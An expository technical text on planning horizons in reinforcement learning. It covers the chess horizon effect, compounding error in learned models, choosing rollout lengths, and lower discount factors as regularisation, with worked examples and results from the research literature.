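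The program can also offer a pawn with a threat so serious that the opponent has to take the pawn first. After three half-moves, the bishop is still on the board and the apparent loss is only the pawn, worth 1, so the program prefers this line. The opponent then takes the bishop on the fourth half-move, bringing the total loss to 4. If the program has more pawns to offer in the same way, it can repeat the mistake on its next turn.

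The computer scientist and chess master Hans Berliner named this the horizon effect in the 1970s. When a fixed-depth search delays a loss until after its last step, it scores the loss as avoided. The program can then give up something valuable for a useless delay. In the example, the error is in the terminal value, which scores a doomed bishop as safe.

The usual remedy is to search unsettled positions further, which chess programmers call quiescence search. At the normal depth limit, the program checks whether a capture or another forcing move is pending. If so, it follows those moves and estimates the position's value only when the position is calm. In the example with one pawn to offer, the extra search finds the capture of the bishop. Offering the pawn now leads to a loss of 4 instead of 3, so the program keeps the pawn.

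This adds depth only where the program detects that something is about to happen. To save time, a program may extend its search only through captures, so it can miss a threat that begins with a quiet move. The position may also look calm at every depth the program can reach if the loss is slow, such as when the opponent needs fifteen moves to exploit a weakness.

### Putting off a reward forever

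A cut-off that moves with the agent can also keep it from ever finishing a task. Suppose a prize starts at 1 and grows by 1 at each step, and the agent can claim it only once. A planner with a five-step window compares the current prize with the next four. Without discounting or a terminal value, it plans to claim the last one, which is the largest. But after it waits a step, the window includes a larger prize, so it waits again.

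The table compares this planner with one that uses γ = 0.9 and has no cut-off.

| Current prize | Prize the five-step planner intends to claim | Value of claiming now, γ = 0.9 | Value of claiming next step, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 9 | 5 | 5.4 |
| 8 | 12 | 8 | 8.1 |
| 9 | 13 | 9 | 9.0 |
| 10 | 14 | 10 | 9.9 |

The discounting planner waits while 0.9 times the next prize is more than the current prize. When the current prize is 9, the two are equal, so the planner claims either 9 or 10. In general, the stopping point is γ/(1−γ), or 99 for γ = 0.99. The five-step planner is still waiting when the prize reaches 1,000, and its total reward is zero.

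The delay can occur even when the prize is bounded, as in the example from Lattimore and Hutter, where it never exceeds 1. A cut-off doesn't always cause the delay. With γ = 0.9, planners with two-step and five-step windows also stop at 9 or 10. Discounting reduces the value of a later prize, and in this problem the planner needs to look only one step ahead to detect when that reduction exceeds the gain from waiting.

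Without discounting, a planner that looks 500 steps ahead plans to claim a larger prize than one with a shorter window, but it still never claims one. A fixed end date would solve this problem. A terminal value would not, because without discounting or a deadline, the unclaimed prize has no finite value to estimate.

Even a planner with no limit on how far it looks ahead can delay forever. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes an agent that can take l days of holiday after √l consecutive days of work. Each day of holiday gives a reward of 1, and work gives none. The best plan for a lifetime of 110 days is to work for 10 days and then rest for 100, and for a lifetime of 10,100 days it is to work for 100 days and then rest for 10,000. The best time to stop working grows without limit as the lifetime does, so an undiscounted agent with an endless life works forever and gets no reward.

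The postponing agent fails because the value of its plan depends on a later step that it never takes. Efroni and colleagues found a related problem in training methods that change a policy gradually. In their example, a walker can stay on the ground, where the reward is 0, or climb onto a tightrope. On the rope, stepping forward leads to a goal with a reward of 1 per step, while hesitating leads to a fall with a reward of, say, −2 per step. The walker stays on the ground because its old policy is to hesitate on the rope.

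A two-step planner correctly finds that climbing and then stepping forward is better. But if training moves the policy only halfway towards this plan, the walker still follows the old rule half the time. It now climbs onto the rope and falls half the time, for an average loss of 0.5 per step afterwards, which is worse than staying on the ground.

One-step planning avoids this because it assumes that the agent will follow the old policy from the next state onwards, so it corrects the hesitation on the rope before it recommends climbing. Efroni and colleagues prove that a planner that looks more than one step ahead is guaranteed to improve the policy in every problem only if the agent adopts the new policy completely.

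### Experiments with different rollout lengths

Banerjee and colleagues tested different rollout lengths on a simulated robot with a perfect, deterministic model. A learned policy proposes each action. Before the robot acts, a safety check simulates that action followed by a backup policy, such as braking. If the backup policy can't bring the robot to a safe state, the system replaces the proposed action.

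An earlier version of the system always switched to the backup policy, which kept the robot safe but often stopped it from getting anywhere. The new version plans H steps ahead, considers only states from which the backup would still work, and adds a terminal value learned during training. On one of the hardest courses, the robot had to pass through openings in two thick rotating walls to reach a goal. With H = 5, the new version intervened about 24 times per run after training and had an average return of 13.0, compared with 240 interventions and an average return of −0.9 for the earlier version.

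The researchers then repeated this course with H set to 1, 5 and 9. With H = 1, the robot earned far less reward than with H = 5 and triggered many more interventions. With H = 9, it reached good performance sooner than with H = 5, but the two settings eventually performed equally well.

This fits the bound. Early in training, the terminal value is poor, so B is large and extra steps make more difference. The researchers saw robots at this stage get past the walls but then fail to head reliably for the goal. As the estimates improve, the longer rollout has less error to compensate for. The planner also supplies some of the experience used to learn the terminal value, which may be another reason for the poor result with H = 1. The comparison covers only one course, so five steps may not be enough elsewhere.

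Longer rollouts also take more computation. The search effort needed to reach ten states at full depth grew roughly exponentially as H rose from 2 to 9. With H = 5, planning took an average of 0.4 seconds per step in unoptimised code.

H didn't affect the safety guarantee, because the safety check uses a separate simulation. That simulation also has a fixed length, but it has to end in a state where the robot can remain safe, so the check doesn't need a terminal value to account for later collisions.

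Vlastelica, Rolínek and Martius (2021), in *Neuro-algorithmic Policies enable Fast Combinatorial Generalization*, varied the planning horizon, H, in several grid-based games. In one, a fox has to reach a jewel without touching moving boxes. A neural network takes two successive images of the game as input and predicts a penalty for entering each cell at each of the next H steps. A standard shortest-path algorithm then finds the route with the lowest total penalty, and the agent takes the first step and plans again. The network learned these penalties by imitating expert players, so the results depend on its predictions as well as on H.

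In games with moving obstacles, shorter horizons lowered the success rate on levels the agent hadn't seen. In a maze with fixed walls, longer horizons didn't help, even though the exit could be many steps away.

The difference arises because the planner plans past step H by assuming that costs stay as they were at the last predicted step. With H = 1, it plans as if nothing will ever move. That is correct in the maze, so the agent can plan a long route from a single prediction. In the fox's game, a gap that is open now may be blocked by a box when the fox arrives, and the planner can anticipate this only if its predictions extend that far.

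## How far ahead can a learned model be trusted?

With a perfect model, only computing time limits how long a rollout can usefully be. Rollouts from a learned model usually stop being useful sooner, because the model's predictions get worse the further ahead they go.

Engineers usually train a model to predict a single step, using recorded examples of a state, an action and the state that followed. To look further ahead, the agent feeds each predicted state back into the model to predict the next one, until the end of the rollout. Any error in one prediction therefore becomes part of the input to the next, a problem researchers call compounding model error.

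### How small errors grow

Suppose a pump controller has learned to predict bearing temperature one hour ahead, with an error of at most 0.1 degrees. Hot bearings cause more friction, so a 1-degree difference between two identical pumps grows to 1.1 degrees in an hour. The first prediction may be wrong by 0.1 degrees. By the second hour that error has grown to 0.11, and the model may add another 0.1, for a total of 0.21. After three hours the error may be 0.33.

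In general, if each prediction adds an error of at most ε, and a difference between two states grows by at most a factor L per step, the error after H steps is at most

ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1)).

The table shows this limit in degrees for ε = 0.1.

| Steps H | L = 0.9 | L = 1 | L = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 5.0 | 116 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 10.0 | 13,780 |

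If a cooling system makes differences shrink by 10% an hour, the error never exceeds 1 degree. If differences grow by 10% an hour, the limit on the error soon becomes too large to be useful to the designer.

The limit holds only if the one-step error stays below ε everywhere the rollout goes. A model's errors are usually smallest near the states in its training data. As errors build up, the rollout can drift into states the pump never visited, where the next prediction may be wrong by much more than 0.1 degrees. An agent that searches for the highest predicted reward can make this worse, because it favours plans whose reward the model overestimates.

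Model errors also affect the predicted return, and a far-sighted agent is more exposed to them. Each error can change every later reward, and a higher discount factor gives those rewards more weight. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, bound the gap between predicted and real return. For the policy that collected the training data, it is at most

2γr_max ε_m/(1−γ)²,

where r_max is the largest possible reward and ε_m is the share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states. With rewards between −1 and 1 and an ε_m of 1%, the limit is 1.8 for γ = 0.9 and 198 for γ = 0.99. No return can be above 100 or below −100 when γ = 0.99, so a limit of 198 guarantees almost nothing.

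*Physics-informed Dyna-Style Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Control* (2021) reports that, in one simulated system, the learned model's predictions matched the true states well for up to 8 steps. The predictions had large errors at 40 steps and were far off at 120.

### When errors stay small

These bounds describe the worst case, and a rollout can stay accurate for much longer. In *Why long model-based rollouts are no reason for bad Q-value estimates* (2024), Wissmann, Hein and colleagues trained small neural networks on 20,000 steps of a standard task in which a cart balances a pole. The actions in the data were random, and the pole fell after about 22 steps on average.

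The researchers then used the networks to simulate hundreds of steps. Even the best model drifted away from the true path when they supplied a fixed sequence of actions, but the rollout stayed close to that path when a policy chose each action from the simulated state. This worked even with a model that had trained for only ten passes through the data and had a much larger one-step error, and only a model trained for a single pass failed.

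The policy keeps errors small by correcting them. If the model predicts too much tilt, the policy pushes the simulated pole back towards upright, and the difference from the real pole shrinks. A tilt that would grow by 10% per step without correction might shrink by 10% with it, which changes L from 1.1 to 0.9.

Wissmann and colleagues also used 1,000-step rollouts to estimate the value of states with γ = 0.99. The typical error was 3.9, compared with 26.1 for a method that learned values from the same data by bootstrapping. When they used these rollouts in training, 23.3% of training rounds produced a policy that balanced the pole in every test, compared with 3.8% for the original method.

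Balancing a pole is a favourable case, because a good policy keeps returning the system to the same state. Feedback corrects errors only in quantities that the policy steers. A pump controller that holds the pressure steady also keeps errors in the predicted pressure small, but it does not correct errors in the predicted bearing wear, which can add up over the rollout.

### Choosing an action or producing training data

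How far ahead a model needs to be accurate also depends on how the agent uses its rollouts. *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2025) lists four uses, including planning at decision time and generating training data.

When an agent plans at decision time, its rollouts start from the present state and directly determine its next action. If the pump controller has no terminal value, its model has to predict 51 consecutive steps accurately enough to include the penalty for overdriving.

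An agent can instead treat simulated steps as extra experience and train a policy or value function on them. Researchers call this Dyna-style learning, after an algorithm Richard Sutton published in 1990. The rollouts can start from any recorded state, and the agent can learn about distant consequences even from one-step rollouts.

Suppose the pump's records include states from every hour between an overdriven hour and the 20-unit loss it causes. A one-step rollout from the state an hour before the loss predicts that loss, so training lowers the state's value. A one-step rollout from the state an hour earlier ends in that lower-valued state, so training lowers the earlier state's value too. After fifty rounds, training has lowered the value of the state immediately after the overdriven hour. The controller can now learn not to overdrive the pump, although no rollout was longer than an hour.

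*Meta-Model-Based Meta-Policy Optimization* (2020) describes short rollouts as having a strong advantage over planning at decision time, because they can train a policy for an unlimited horizon. The records still have to cover the states in between, and the model has to predict each step correctly, because the value function passes back the model's one-step errors along with correct information.

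### Branched rollouts

Janner and colleagues showed in 2019 that short rollouts of this kind work well with neural networks. They used *branched rollouts*, which start from states the agent has actually visited and follow the current policy for k simulated steps. Some earlier methods started every rollout at the beginning of the task, so they needed rollouts as long as the task, and their designers often tested these methods on shortened versions of standard tasks.

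The starting states are real, but they may be out of date. Earlier versions of the policy collected them, and the current policy might visit different ones. A longer rollout moves the simulated data closer to what the current policy would experience, but it also adds model error. Janner and colleagues' limit on the resulting gap in return simplifies to

(2r_max/(1−γ)) × (γ^k ε_π/(1−γ) + kε_m).

ε_π measures how much the current policy's choices differ from those of the policy that collected the data, and ε_m is the model's one-step error under the current policy. Inside the second bracket, adding one step to a k-step rollout reduces the term for stale data by γ^k ε_π and increases the term for model error by ε_m. The best rollout length is therefore the k at which γ^k ε_π falls to ε_m.

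With γ = 0.99 and ε_π = 0.1, the best rollout length is 11 steps for a model error of 0.09 and 69 steps for a model error of 0.05. If the model error is 0.1 or more, the best length is zero.

The model has learned from an older policy's data, so its error under the current policy is unknown. Janner and colleagues' more cautious bound assumes that the change of policy can add 2ε_π to the model's error. Each extra rollout step then adds more error than it could remove, so the best choice under this bound is not to use the model at all. But in their measurements, the error grew more slowly with policy change when the model was trained on more data. This gave them a reason to use short rollouts, although they still chose the length by experiment.

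On a simulated one-legged robot, the best schedule increased the rollout length from 1 to 15 steps during training, but keeping it at 1 retained much of the benefit. The model was accurate enough for 200-step rollouts, but these trained the policy less well than short ones. Rollouts of 500 steps were too inaccurate for effective learning. On a four-legged robot, the method performed as well after 300,000 real steps as a leading model-free method did after 3 million.

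*A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) estimates how much branching reduces the effect of model error. The effect grows with 1/(1−γ)² for full rollouts and with 1/((1−γ)(1−β)) for short branched rollouts, where β is the discount factor that sets their length. With γ = 0.99 and β = 0.9, branching reduces the factor from 10,000 to 1,000.

### Using two rollout lengths

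Simulated steps can bring stale data up to date and improve the estimate of an action's value. *Double Horizon Model-Based Policy Optimization* (Kubo, Parmas and Ishii, 2025) argues that these two purposes need rollouts of different lengths.

Their agent first simulates 20 steps from a recorded state and stores the states it reaches, which resemble those its current policy would visit. It then starts a separate 5-step rollout from each of a sample of these states. It sums the rewards over the five steps and a terminal value, and uses the total to train both its policy and its value function.

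The second rollout has to be short because an action's effects can multiply with each simulated step. To improve its policy, the agent calculates how a small change in the policy would affect the total, which means following each action's effect through all the later steps. If each step could enlarge an effect by half, five steps could enlarge it about 8 times and twenty steps about 3,300 times, which would make the estimates too erratic for stable training. A shorter rollout reduces this problem but makes the agent depend more on its terminal value.

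Kubo and colleagues tested each part on ten simulated control tasks, using eight random seeds. Leaving out either rollout made learning slower. They also varied the rollout lengths one at a time, trying 0, 10, 20 and 40 steps for the first and 1 to 9 for the second. In these tests, a fairly long first rollout and a second one of about five steps worked best.

On five standard robot tasks, the new method needed about as little real experience as MACURA, which *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues, 2024) introduced as an improvement on Janner and colleagues' method. The new method took 3 to 5 hours of computation per task, compared with 33 to 104 hours for MACURA, mainly because it updated its policy less often. On 18 other tasks, it clearly outperformed Dreamer v3, an agent that learns inside a compact model of its environment.

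The agent's discount factor was 0.995, so a reward 200 steps away kept 37% of its weight. Its two rollouts together covered at most 25 steps, and the value function had to estimate all later rewards.

The same rollout lengths may not work with other models. When Kubo and colleagues added the first rollout to an existing agent, longer rollouts led to poor learning or a later collapse. That agent used a single deterministic model, which they suggest may introduce the same bias at every step. Their own method uses eight networks and picks one at random for each prediction.

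### What a perfect model would add

If compounding error were the main limit on rollouts, long rollouts should be much more useful with a perfect model. Palenicek, Lutter and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* by replacing the learned model with the environment's own simulator. They studied value expansion, in which an agent trains its value function or its policy on the total of the rewards from an H-step rollout and a terminal value. Kubo and colleagues' agent does this with a 5-step rollout.

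On five control tasks, the researchers set H to values from 0 to 30. Adding steps usually helped up to about H = 5, but each step helped less than the one before. Beyond that, learning did not improve and sometimes got worse. At the same H, a learned model did almost as well as the perfect model.

*Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods* (Palenicek, Lutter and colleagues, 2024) extended the study to four simple video games and combined the results from the control tasks. Only agents that trained their value functions with the perfect model gained from simulated steps, and the largest gain in final performance was about 20%.

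The researchers tested whether noise caused the pattern, since a longer rollout adds up more random outcomes and so gives a noisier total. The pattern remained when they removed the randomness from the policy, and when they averaged up to 30 rollouts for each estimate. Training a policy through long rollouts did produce unstable updates, starting at 3 steps with the perfect model and at 20 with the learned one on a simulated running robot. Training a value function produced no such instability, but its gains also levelled off, and the researchers did not find out why.

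The main limit in these tasks therefore seems to be how the agent learns from its rollouts. Even with a perfect model, the agent still relies on a learned terminal value, and with γ = 0.99, a 30-step rollout passes on 74% of any error in that value. An agent may also get the same benefit without a model. A method that reused recorded sequences of real steps performed about as well as value expansion and ran up to 15 times faster.

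Palenicek and colleagues left out Dyna-style methods because a perfect model would clearly help them by supplying unlimited data as good as real experience. They also measured how quickly agents learned tasks such as running, where rewards arrive at every step. An accurate long rollout could matter more in a problem like the pump's, where the main penalty for an action arrives fifty steps later.

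### Choosing the rollout length during learning

A model's accuracy can vary between states, so a single rollout length can be too long in some states and too short in others. MACURA trains several networks on different samples of the data, compares their predictions at every simulated step, and stops a rollout when their disagreement passes a threshold.

In 2025, Frauenknecht and colleagues introduced Infoprop, which also keeps a running total of the uncertainty that model error adds. A rollout can therefore end after one large error or many small ones. Infoprop also corrects the spread of the predictions. Suppose random variation in the environment has a standard deviation of 3 and disagreement among the model's networks has a standard deviation of 4. An ordinary rollout that picks a network at random includes both, so its predictions have a standard deviation of 5 and vary more than real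 outcomes. Infoprop estimates the two sources separately and brings the standard deviation back to about 3. In standard robot tasks, Infoprop allowed substantially longer rollouts, and the researchers report better results than earlier Dyna-style methods.

Both methods use disagreement between the networks to detect error, and Infoprop assumes that the networks have no substantial shared bias. If the pump's records leave out bearing wear, all the networks may make the same mistake and forecast no repair bill.

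In *Adaptive Rollout Length for Model-Based RL Using Model-Free Deep RL*, Bhatia, Thomas and Zilberstein (2022) trained a second learner to set the rollout length. Every 10,000 steps, it could raise the length by half, halve it or leave it unchanged. It based this choice on the current length, the agent's performance, the model's recent errors and the amount of real experience still available. The table shows average scores over 100 training runs on two standard tasks, where scores closer to zero are better.

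| Rollout length | Mountain Car | Acrobot |
|---|---|---|
| No model | −188.9 | −151.3 |
| Always 16 | −166.0 | −142.8 |
| Always 32 | −170.0 | −148.1 |
| Falling from 32 to 0 | −166.7 | −148.0 |
| Rising from 0 to 32 | −168.0 | −144.6 |
| Rising to 32, then falling to 0 | −165.8 | −140.5 |
| Set by the second learner | −160.0 | −130.7 |

The second learner did best on both tasks, but it had first practised on 2,000 complete training runs in simulation. The method therefore needs a simulation that resembles the real task and takes little compute to run.

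Janner and colleagues' best schedule lengthened rollouts as the model improved. Bhatia and colleagues found that shorter rollouts generally worked better late in training, probably because the agent by then had enough real data to need the model less. Their evidence is mixed, since a steadily falling length did slightly worse than a rising one on Acrobot, and they warn that the pattern may not hold for other tasks.

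### Training models to predict further ahead

Another way to reduce compounding error is to train the model on its own outputs, as in earlier work that Janner and colleagues mention. Suppose the pump's records show bearing temperatures of 60, 62 and 64 degrees in successive hours, but the model predicts 63 for the second hour. Ordinary training uses 62 as the input and 64 as the correct answer. Training on the model's own outputs replaces the 62 with 63, so the model learns to compensate for its earlier error. The drawback is that the model also learns to predict 64 when the bearings really are at 63 degrees, although they may reach 65 an hour later.

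A model can also predict a distant state in a single step, without feeding its predictions back in. But the state fifty hours from now depends on the actions taken in between. If the model takes all fifty actions as input, the possible sequences far outnumber those in any data it could learn from. If it instead predicts the result of following a particular policy, its predictions become out of date when that policy changes.

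In 2020, Janner, Igor Mordatch and Sergey Levine proposed the gamma-model, which predicts the state at a random future step. Each step's probability is proportional to its discount weight, so later steps are less likely. The value of the present state is the average reward in the predicted states divided by 1−γ. If the pump earns an average of 8 units an hour in those states and γ = 0.99, the value is 800 units. The agent doesn't need a long rollout to calculate this, but the model learns by bootstrapping from its own predictions for the next state, so errors can still accumulate during training.

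## Can planning over a shorter horizon than the task's give better decisions?

An agent with a learned model may earn more reward over a long task if it plans with a guidance discount factor lower than the one its owner uses to judge the result, even when computing time is unlimited. The agent then ignores some real consequences, but it is also less likely to act on consequences that exist only in its model.

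Suppose a pump controller has tried two settings five times each. Setting A earns 10 units an hour and setting B earns 9. After an hour the pump is either cool or warm, and a cool pump earns 10 more units in the next hour. Each setting actually leaves the pump cool half the time, but in the controller's records the pump was cool three times out of five after B and twice out of five after A. With a discount factor of γ, the controller's model therefore values the next hour 2γ units higher after B than after A. If γ is above 0.5, the controller wrongly chooses B.

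With γ = 0.99, the controller makes this mistake in 38% of cases, purely because of chance variation in its records. With γ = 0.4 it makes the mistake in 17%, because B then has to look better by at least two trials in five. Collecting fifty trials of each setting would reduce the rate to 14% even at γ = 0.99. However, if B really did leave the pump cool 20 percentage points more often, it would be the better setting, and a controller with γ = 0.4 would reject it even with a perfect model.

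### A larger γ makes more policies possible

Jiang and colleagues explain the benefit of a lower γ by comparing planning to statistical overfitting. A statistician who tries many formulas on a small data set will probably find one that fits well by luck but predicts badly. Trying fewer formulas reduces this risk. In planning, policies correspond to the formulas, and the agent picks the policy that scores best in its learned model.

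Jiang and colleagues fix the states, actions and rewards, and count every policy that would be optimal under at least one transition function (the probability that each action leads to each state). At γ = 0 there is only one such policy, provided no state has two equally rewarding actions, because the agent takes the action with the largest immediate reward wherever it leads.

They then prove that raising γ never removes a policy from this set. If a policy is optimal in some environment at γ = 0.5, it is also optimal at γ = 0.9 in a slower version of that environment, which stays in the same state with probability 0.889 at each step and otherwise moves as before. This is because every policy's value in the slower version at γ = 0.9 is five times its value in the original at γ = 0.5, so the policies rank in the same order.

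Finally, they prove that at some γ below 1 the set holds at least |A|^(|S|−2) policies, where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states, provided the highest reward isn't available in every state. For almost any policy, they construct an environment where following the policy takes the agent permanently to the state with the highest reward, and any other action takes it permanently to a worse one. With γ close enough to 1, this permanent difference outweighs any immediate reward. The proof has to fix the policy's choices in those two states, so the exponent is |S|−2.

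With 10 states and 2 actions, there are 1,024 policies, and the theorem guarantees that at least 256 of them could be optimal. With two actions, the guaranteed number is only a quarter of the policies, although Jiang and colleagues describe it as almost all of them.

The theorem doesn't show whether the set grows gradually or suddenly. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Abel and colleagues, 2018) estimated this by generating random transition functions for problems of the same size. The number of different optimal policies rose gradually, from 1 at γ = 0 to about 20 at γ = 0.99. This count is far below 256 because random sampling is very unlikely to produce the special environments that the proof uses.

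### The two parts of the planning loss

Jiang and colleagues use this count to limit the planning loss, the gap between the agent's policy and the best one under the task's discount factor, γ_eval. Suppose the rewards are known and lie between 0 and R_max, and the agent has estimated the transitions from n samples of each action in each state. Then, with probability at least 1−δ, the planning loss is at most

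R_max (γ_eval − γ)/((1−γ_eval)(1−γ)) + (2R_max/(1−γ)²) √(ln(2|S||A||Π|/δ)/(2n)),

where |Π| is the number of policies that could be optimal at the guidance discount factor γ.

The first term bounds the loss from planning over a shorter horizon. It equals R_max times the total discount weight the agent leaves out, 1/(1−γ_eval) − 1/(1−γ), and falls to zero as γ rises to γ_eval.

The term after the plus sign is an upper limit on the loss from model error, and it rises with γ. It contains one factor of 1/(1−γ) because the values the agent estimates can be that large, and a second because an error can recur at every later step. The factor of 2 allows for overrating one policy while underrating another, as in the limit for terminal values. The logarithm allows for the number of estimates that could be wrong by chance. The term is inversely proportional to the square root of n, so halving it takes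 four times as much data.

The table shows the sum of the two terms for a problem with 10 states, 2 actions, rewards between 0 and 1, γ_eval = 0.99 and δ = 5%. For simplicity, the calculation treats all 1,024 policies as possible at every γ.

| Guidance γ | Limit on loss from the shorter horizon | Total, n = 10,000 | Total, n = 100,000 | Total, n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 99.1 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
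| 0.5 | 98 | 98.2 | 98.1 | 98.0 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 95.2 | 91.7 | 90.5 |
| 0.95 | 80 | 100.9 | 86.6 | 82.1 |
| 0.97 | 67 | 124.6 | 85.0 | 72.5 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 522 | 165 | 52.2 |

The γ with the lowest total rises from 0.9 to 0.97 to 0.99 as the data increase. But no policy can lose more than 100 units in this problem, so most of these limits guarantee very little.

The number of policies also matters less than one might expect from the theorem, because it appears inside a logarithm and a square root. Raising it from 1 to 1,024 increases the model-error term by 43%, while raising γ from 0 to 0.99 multiplies that term by another 10,000 because of the factor 1/(1−γ)². Arumugam and colleagues likewise found that the shape of the bound hardly depended on how they estimated the number of policies.

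Jiang and colleagues also proved a version for agents that have to estimate the rewards. It replaces the count with Rademacher complexity, a measure of how closely a set of functions can match random noise. They didn't prove that this measure always rises with γ, but it did on average across 10,000 random problems.

### Experiments with random problems

Jiang and colleagues tested the prediction on 1,000 random problems with 10 states and 2 actions. Each action could lead to five of the states, with random probabilities, and the average rewards were random numbers between 0 and 1. The task's discount factor was 0.99. For each problem, they generated 1,000 data sets at each of four sizes, from 5 to 50 trajectories of ten random actions. They built a model from each data set, found the model's best policy for each of eleven values of γ from 0 to 0.99, and scored each policy in the true problem.

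The loss fell and then rose as γ increased. The best γ was positively correlated with the amount of data in almost every problem, but its average stayed between about 0.4 and 0.65, far below 0.99. In a related test, a higher γ always looked better when the researchers scored the policies in the learned model itself, which is the usual sign of overfitting.

The largest data sets had about 25 samples of each action in each state. With so few samples, the bound is lowest at γ = 0, so it correctly predicts the direction of the effect but not the best γ.

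To choose γ in practice, Jiang and colleagues used cross-validation. They divided the data into three parts, planned with a model built from two of them and scored the policy in a model built from the third. They repeated this for each part and chose the γ with the best average score. The resulting loss was close to that of the best fixed γ at every data size. They warn that a model built from a small sample contains too little randomness, which can make a short-sighted policy look better than it is.

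They also tested a planner with an accurate model. In RockSample, a simulated rover explores a map to collect rocks without knowing in advance which ones are valuable. Before each action, the planner, a search method called UCT, simulated 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 possible futures up to a fixed depth, which they varied up to 20 steps. Episodes usually lasted hundreds of steps, but the best depth was always between the shortest and longest they tried, and it rose with the number of simulations. Because the model was accurate, the errors came from sampling only a few of the possible futures.

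Planners can also reduce overfitting without shortening the horizon. Arumugam and colleagues kept γ at 0.99 and made the planner assume that it would sometimes act at random. A moderate amount of randomness worked best, and the best amount fell as the data increased. In a simulated moon landing, they varied the size of the policy's neural network. Performance in the learned model kept improving as the network grew, but performance in the real task got worse beyond about 250 units.

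### Tetris and approximate values

Petrik and Scherrer had already found a similar effect, with a different source of error, in *Biasing Approximate Dynamic Programming with a Lower Discount Factor*. They studied agents that know the rules of a problem with too many states to store a value for each. These agents instead estimate values from a few features, such as the height of the stack in Tetris.

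A line removed in Tetris counts the same whenever the player removes it, so the natural discount factor γ is 1. The agent removed about 4,000 lines per game with γ = 1 and slightly more than 20,000 with γ between 0.84 and 0.88, even though the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), was only six to eight moves at those lower values.

Petrik and Scherrer first explain why a shorter horizon can help by adding the loss from lowering the discount factor γ to the loss from approximation, much as Jiang and colleagues later did for limited data. In the standard bound, the approximation loss grows with 1/(1−γ)³, so reducing γ lowers it quickly. For a problem with a natural γ of 0.9 and an error at each update of 1% of the largest possible value, their formula gives a best γ of about 0.77. But they also show that this bound can be far too pessimistic, because the true loss in a fixed problem grows no faster than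 1/(1−γ). Reducing γ may therefore not lower the approximation loss enough to offset the loss from giving later rewards less weight.

Their other explanation depends on how often rewards arrive. A Tetris piece covers four squares and a line has ten, so the player removes a line every 2.5 moves on average, while the approximation adds an error at every move. If the natural γ is 0.99, reducing it to 0.86 cuts the total weight on the errors by 93 and the total weight on evenly spaced rewards by only 37. But their calculation predicts an improvement only if the errors are large, equivalent to at least 0.4 of a line per move.

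### Discounting as a penalty on value estimates

A low γ can help an agent that has no model and doesn't plan. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, studied temporal-difference learning, which adjusts the estimated value V of each state towards the next reward plus γ times the estimated value of the next state. They prove that using a lower γ gives exactly the same estimates as using γ_eval with a penalty of λV² for each state, where

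λ = (γ_eval − γ)/(2γ).

To make the match exact, the designer must also multiply the rewards by γ_eval/γ and divide the learning rate by the same ratio. With γ_eval = 0.99, reducing γ to 0.9 gives λ = 0.05, and reducing it to 0.5 gives λ = 0.49. The penalty pulls estimates towards zero, so a few lucky records inflate a state's estimated value less. Statisticians call this kind of penalty regularisation.

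The penalty applies each time the agent learns from a record, so it has little effect on states that are rare in the data and none on states that are missing. Amit and colleagues therefore expected a lower γ to help less when the data cover the states unevenly, and experiments on small grids confirmed this. A lower γ also helped more when there was less data and when the process had a long mixing time, meaning that its state depends on where it started for many steps. A short run of such a process covers less of the state space.

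The researchers then trained simulated robots with at most 200,000 steps of experience and scored them without discounting. The best γ was around 0.99 with 200,000 steps and generally lower with fewer. Results differed widely between robots. Penalizing large network parameters, a common alternative to lowering γ, sometimes worked better and sometimes worse.

### Learning from fixed records

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns only from existing records. It can't test an action that its estimates wrongly favour, so poor coverage of the states does more harm. In *On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2022) derive an upper limit on the loss that again has one part that falls and one that rises as γ increases. The rising part depends on the amount of data divided by a coefficient, which is large when the records rarely cover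 what the best policy would do. Making this coefficient four times larger has about the same effect as losing three-quarters of the data.

The simulated robots were trained on 50 recorded runs of medium quality plus up to 100 fragments of random behaviour. The table shows average scores over three random seeds for TD3+BC, a method that keeps the learned policy close to the recorded actions. A score of 100 is roughly expert level.

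| Random fragments added | Walker, γ = 0.99 | Walker, γ = 0.95 | Hopper, γ = 0.99 | Hopper, γ = 0.95 | Cheetah, γ = 0.99 | Cheetah, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.0 | 52.2 | 52.5 | 51.0 | 45.3 | 46.9 |
| 10 | 60.9 | 45.7 | 15.4 | 47.9 | 45.7 | 47.3 |
| 50 | 4.3 | 46.8 | 3.0 | 47.0 | 45.9 | 47.3 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 46.6 | 1.5 | 46.3 | 47.3 | 46.1 |

The lower γ prevented a collapse on two robots and made almost no difference on the third. When the records were clean, it lowered the walker's score by about 10 points. Hu and colleagues also found that the best γ rose as they added more medium-quality runs, and they recommend a higher γ for large data sets.

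Hu and colleagues prove that a lower γ is also a form of caution. Planning with γ = 0.95 gives the same policy as planning with γ = 0.99 while assuming a 4% chance at each step that the environment jumps to the worst possible state. A lower γ can therefore partly replace other safeguards. In a task where a robotic hand manipulates a pen, one learning method with no other protection against poor data scored 97.1 with γ = 0.95 and 3.6 with γ = 0.99. But the method generally did worse than the best specialised methods, which Hu and colleagues attribute to applying the same caution in every state, however much is known about it.

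### When the agent sees only part of the state

Real agents often can't observe everything that matters. Lefebvre and Durand (2025) argue in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* that this makes shorter horizons more attractive. They use the Blackwell discount factor, the value of γ above which the best policy no longer changes. Raising γ beyond it can't improve the agent's plan, but it still makes the plan more sensitive to model error.

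One experiment used 10,000 random ten-state problems and merged states into fewer observations, so the agent could no longer tell some states apart. The Blackwell discount factor tended to fall as the number of observations fell. With only one observation it was zero, because in the merged problem no action can change what the agent sees next.

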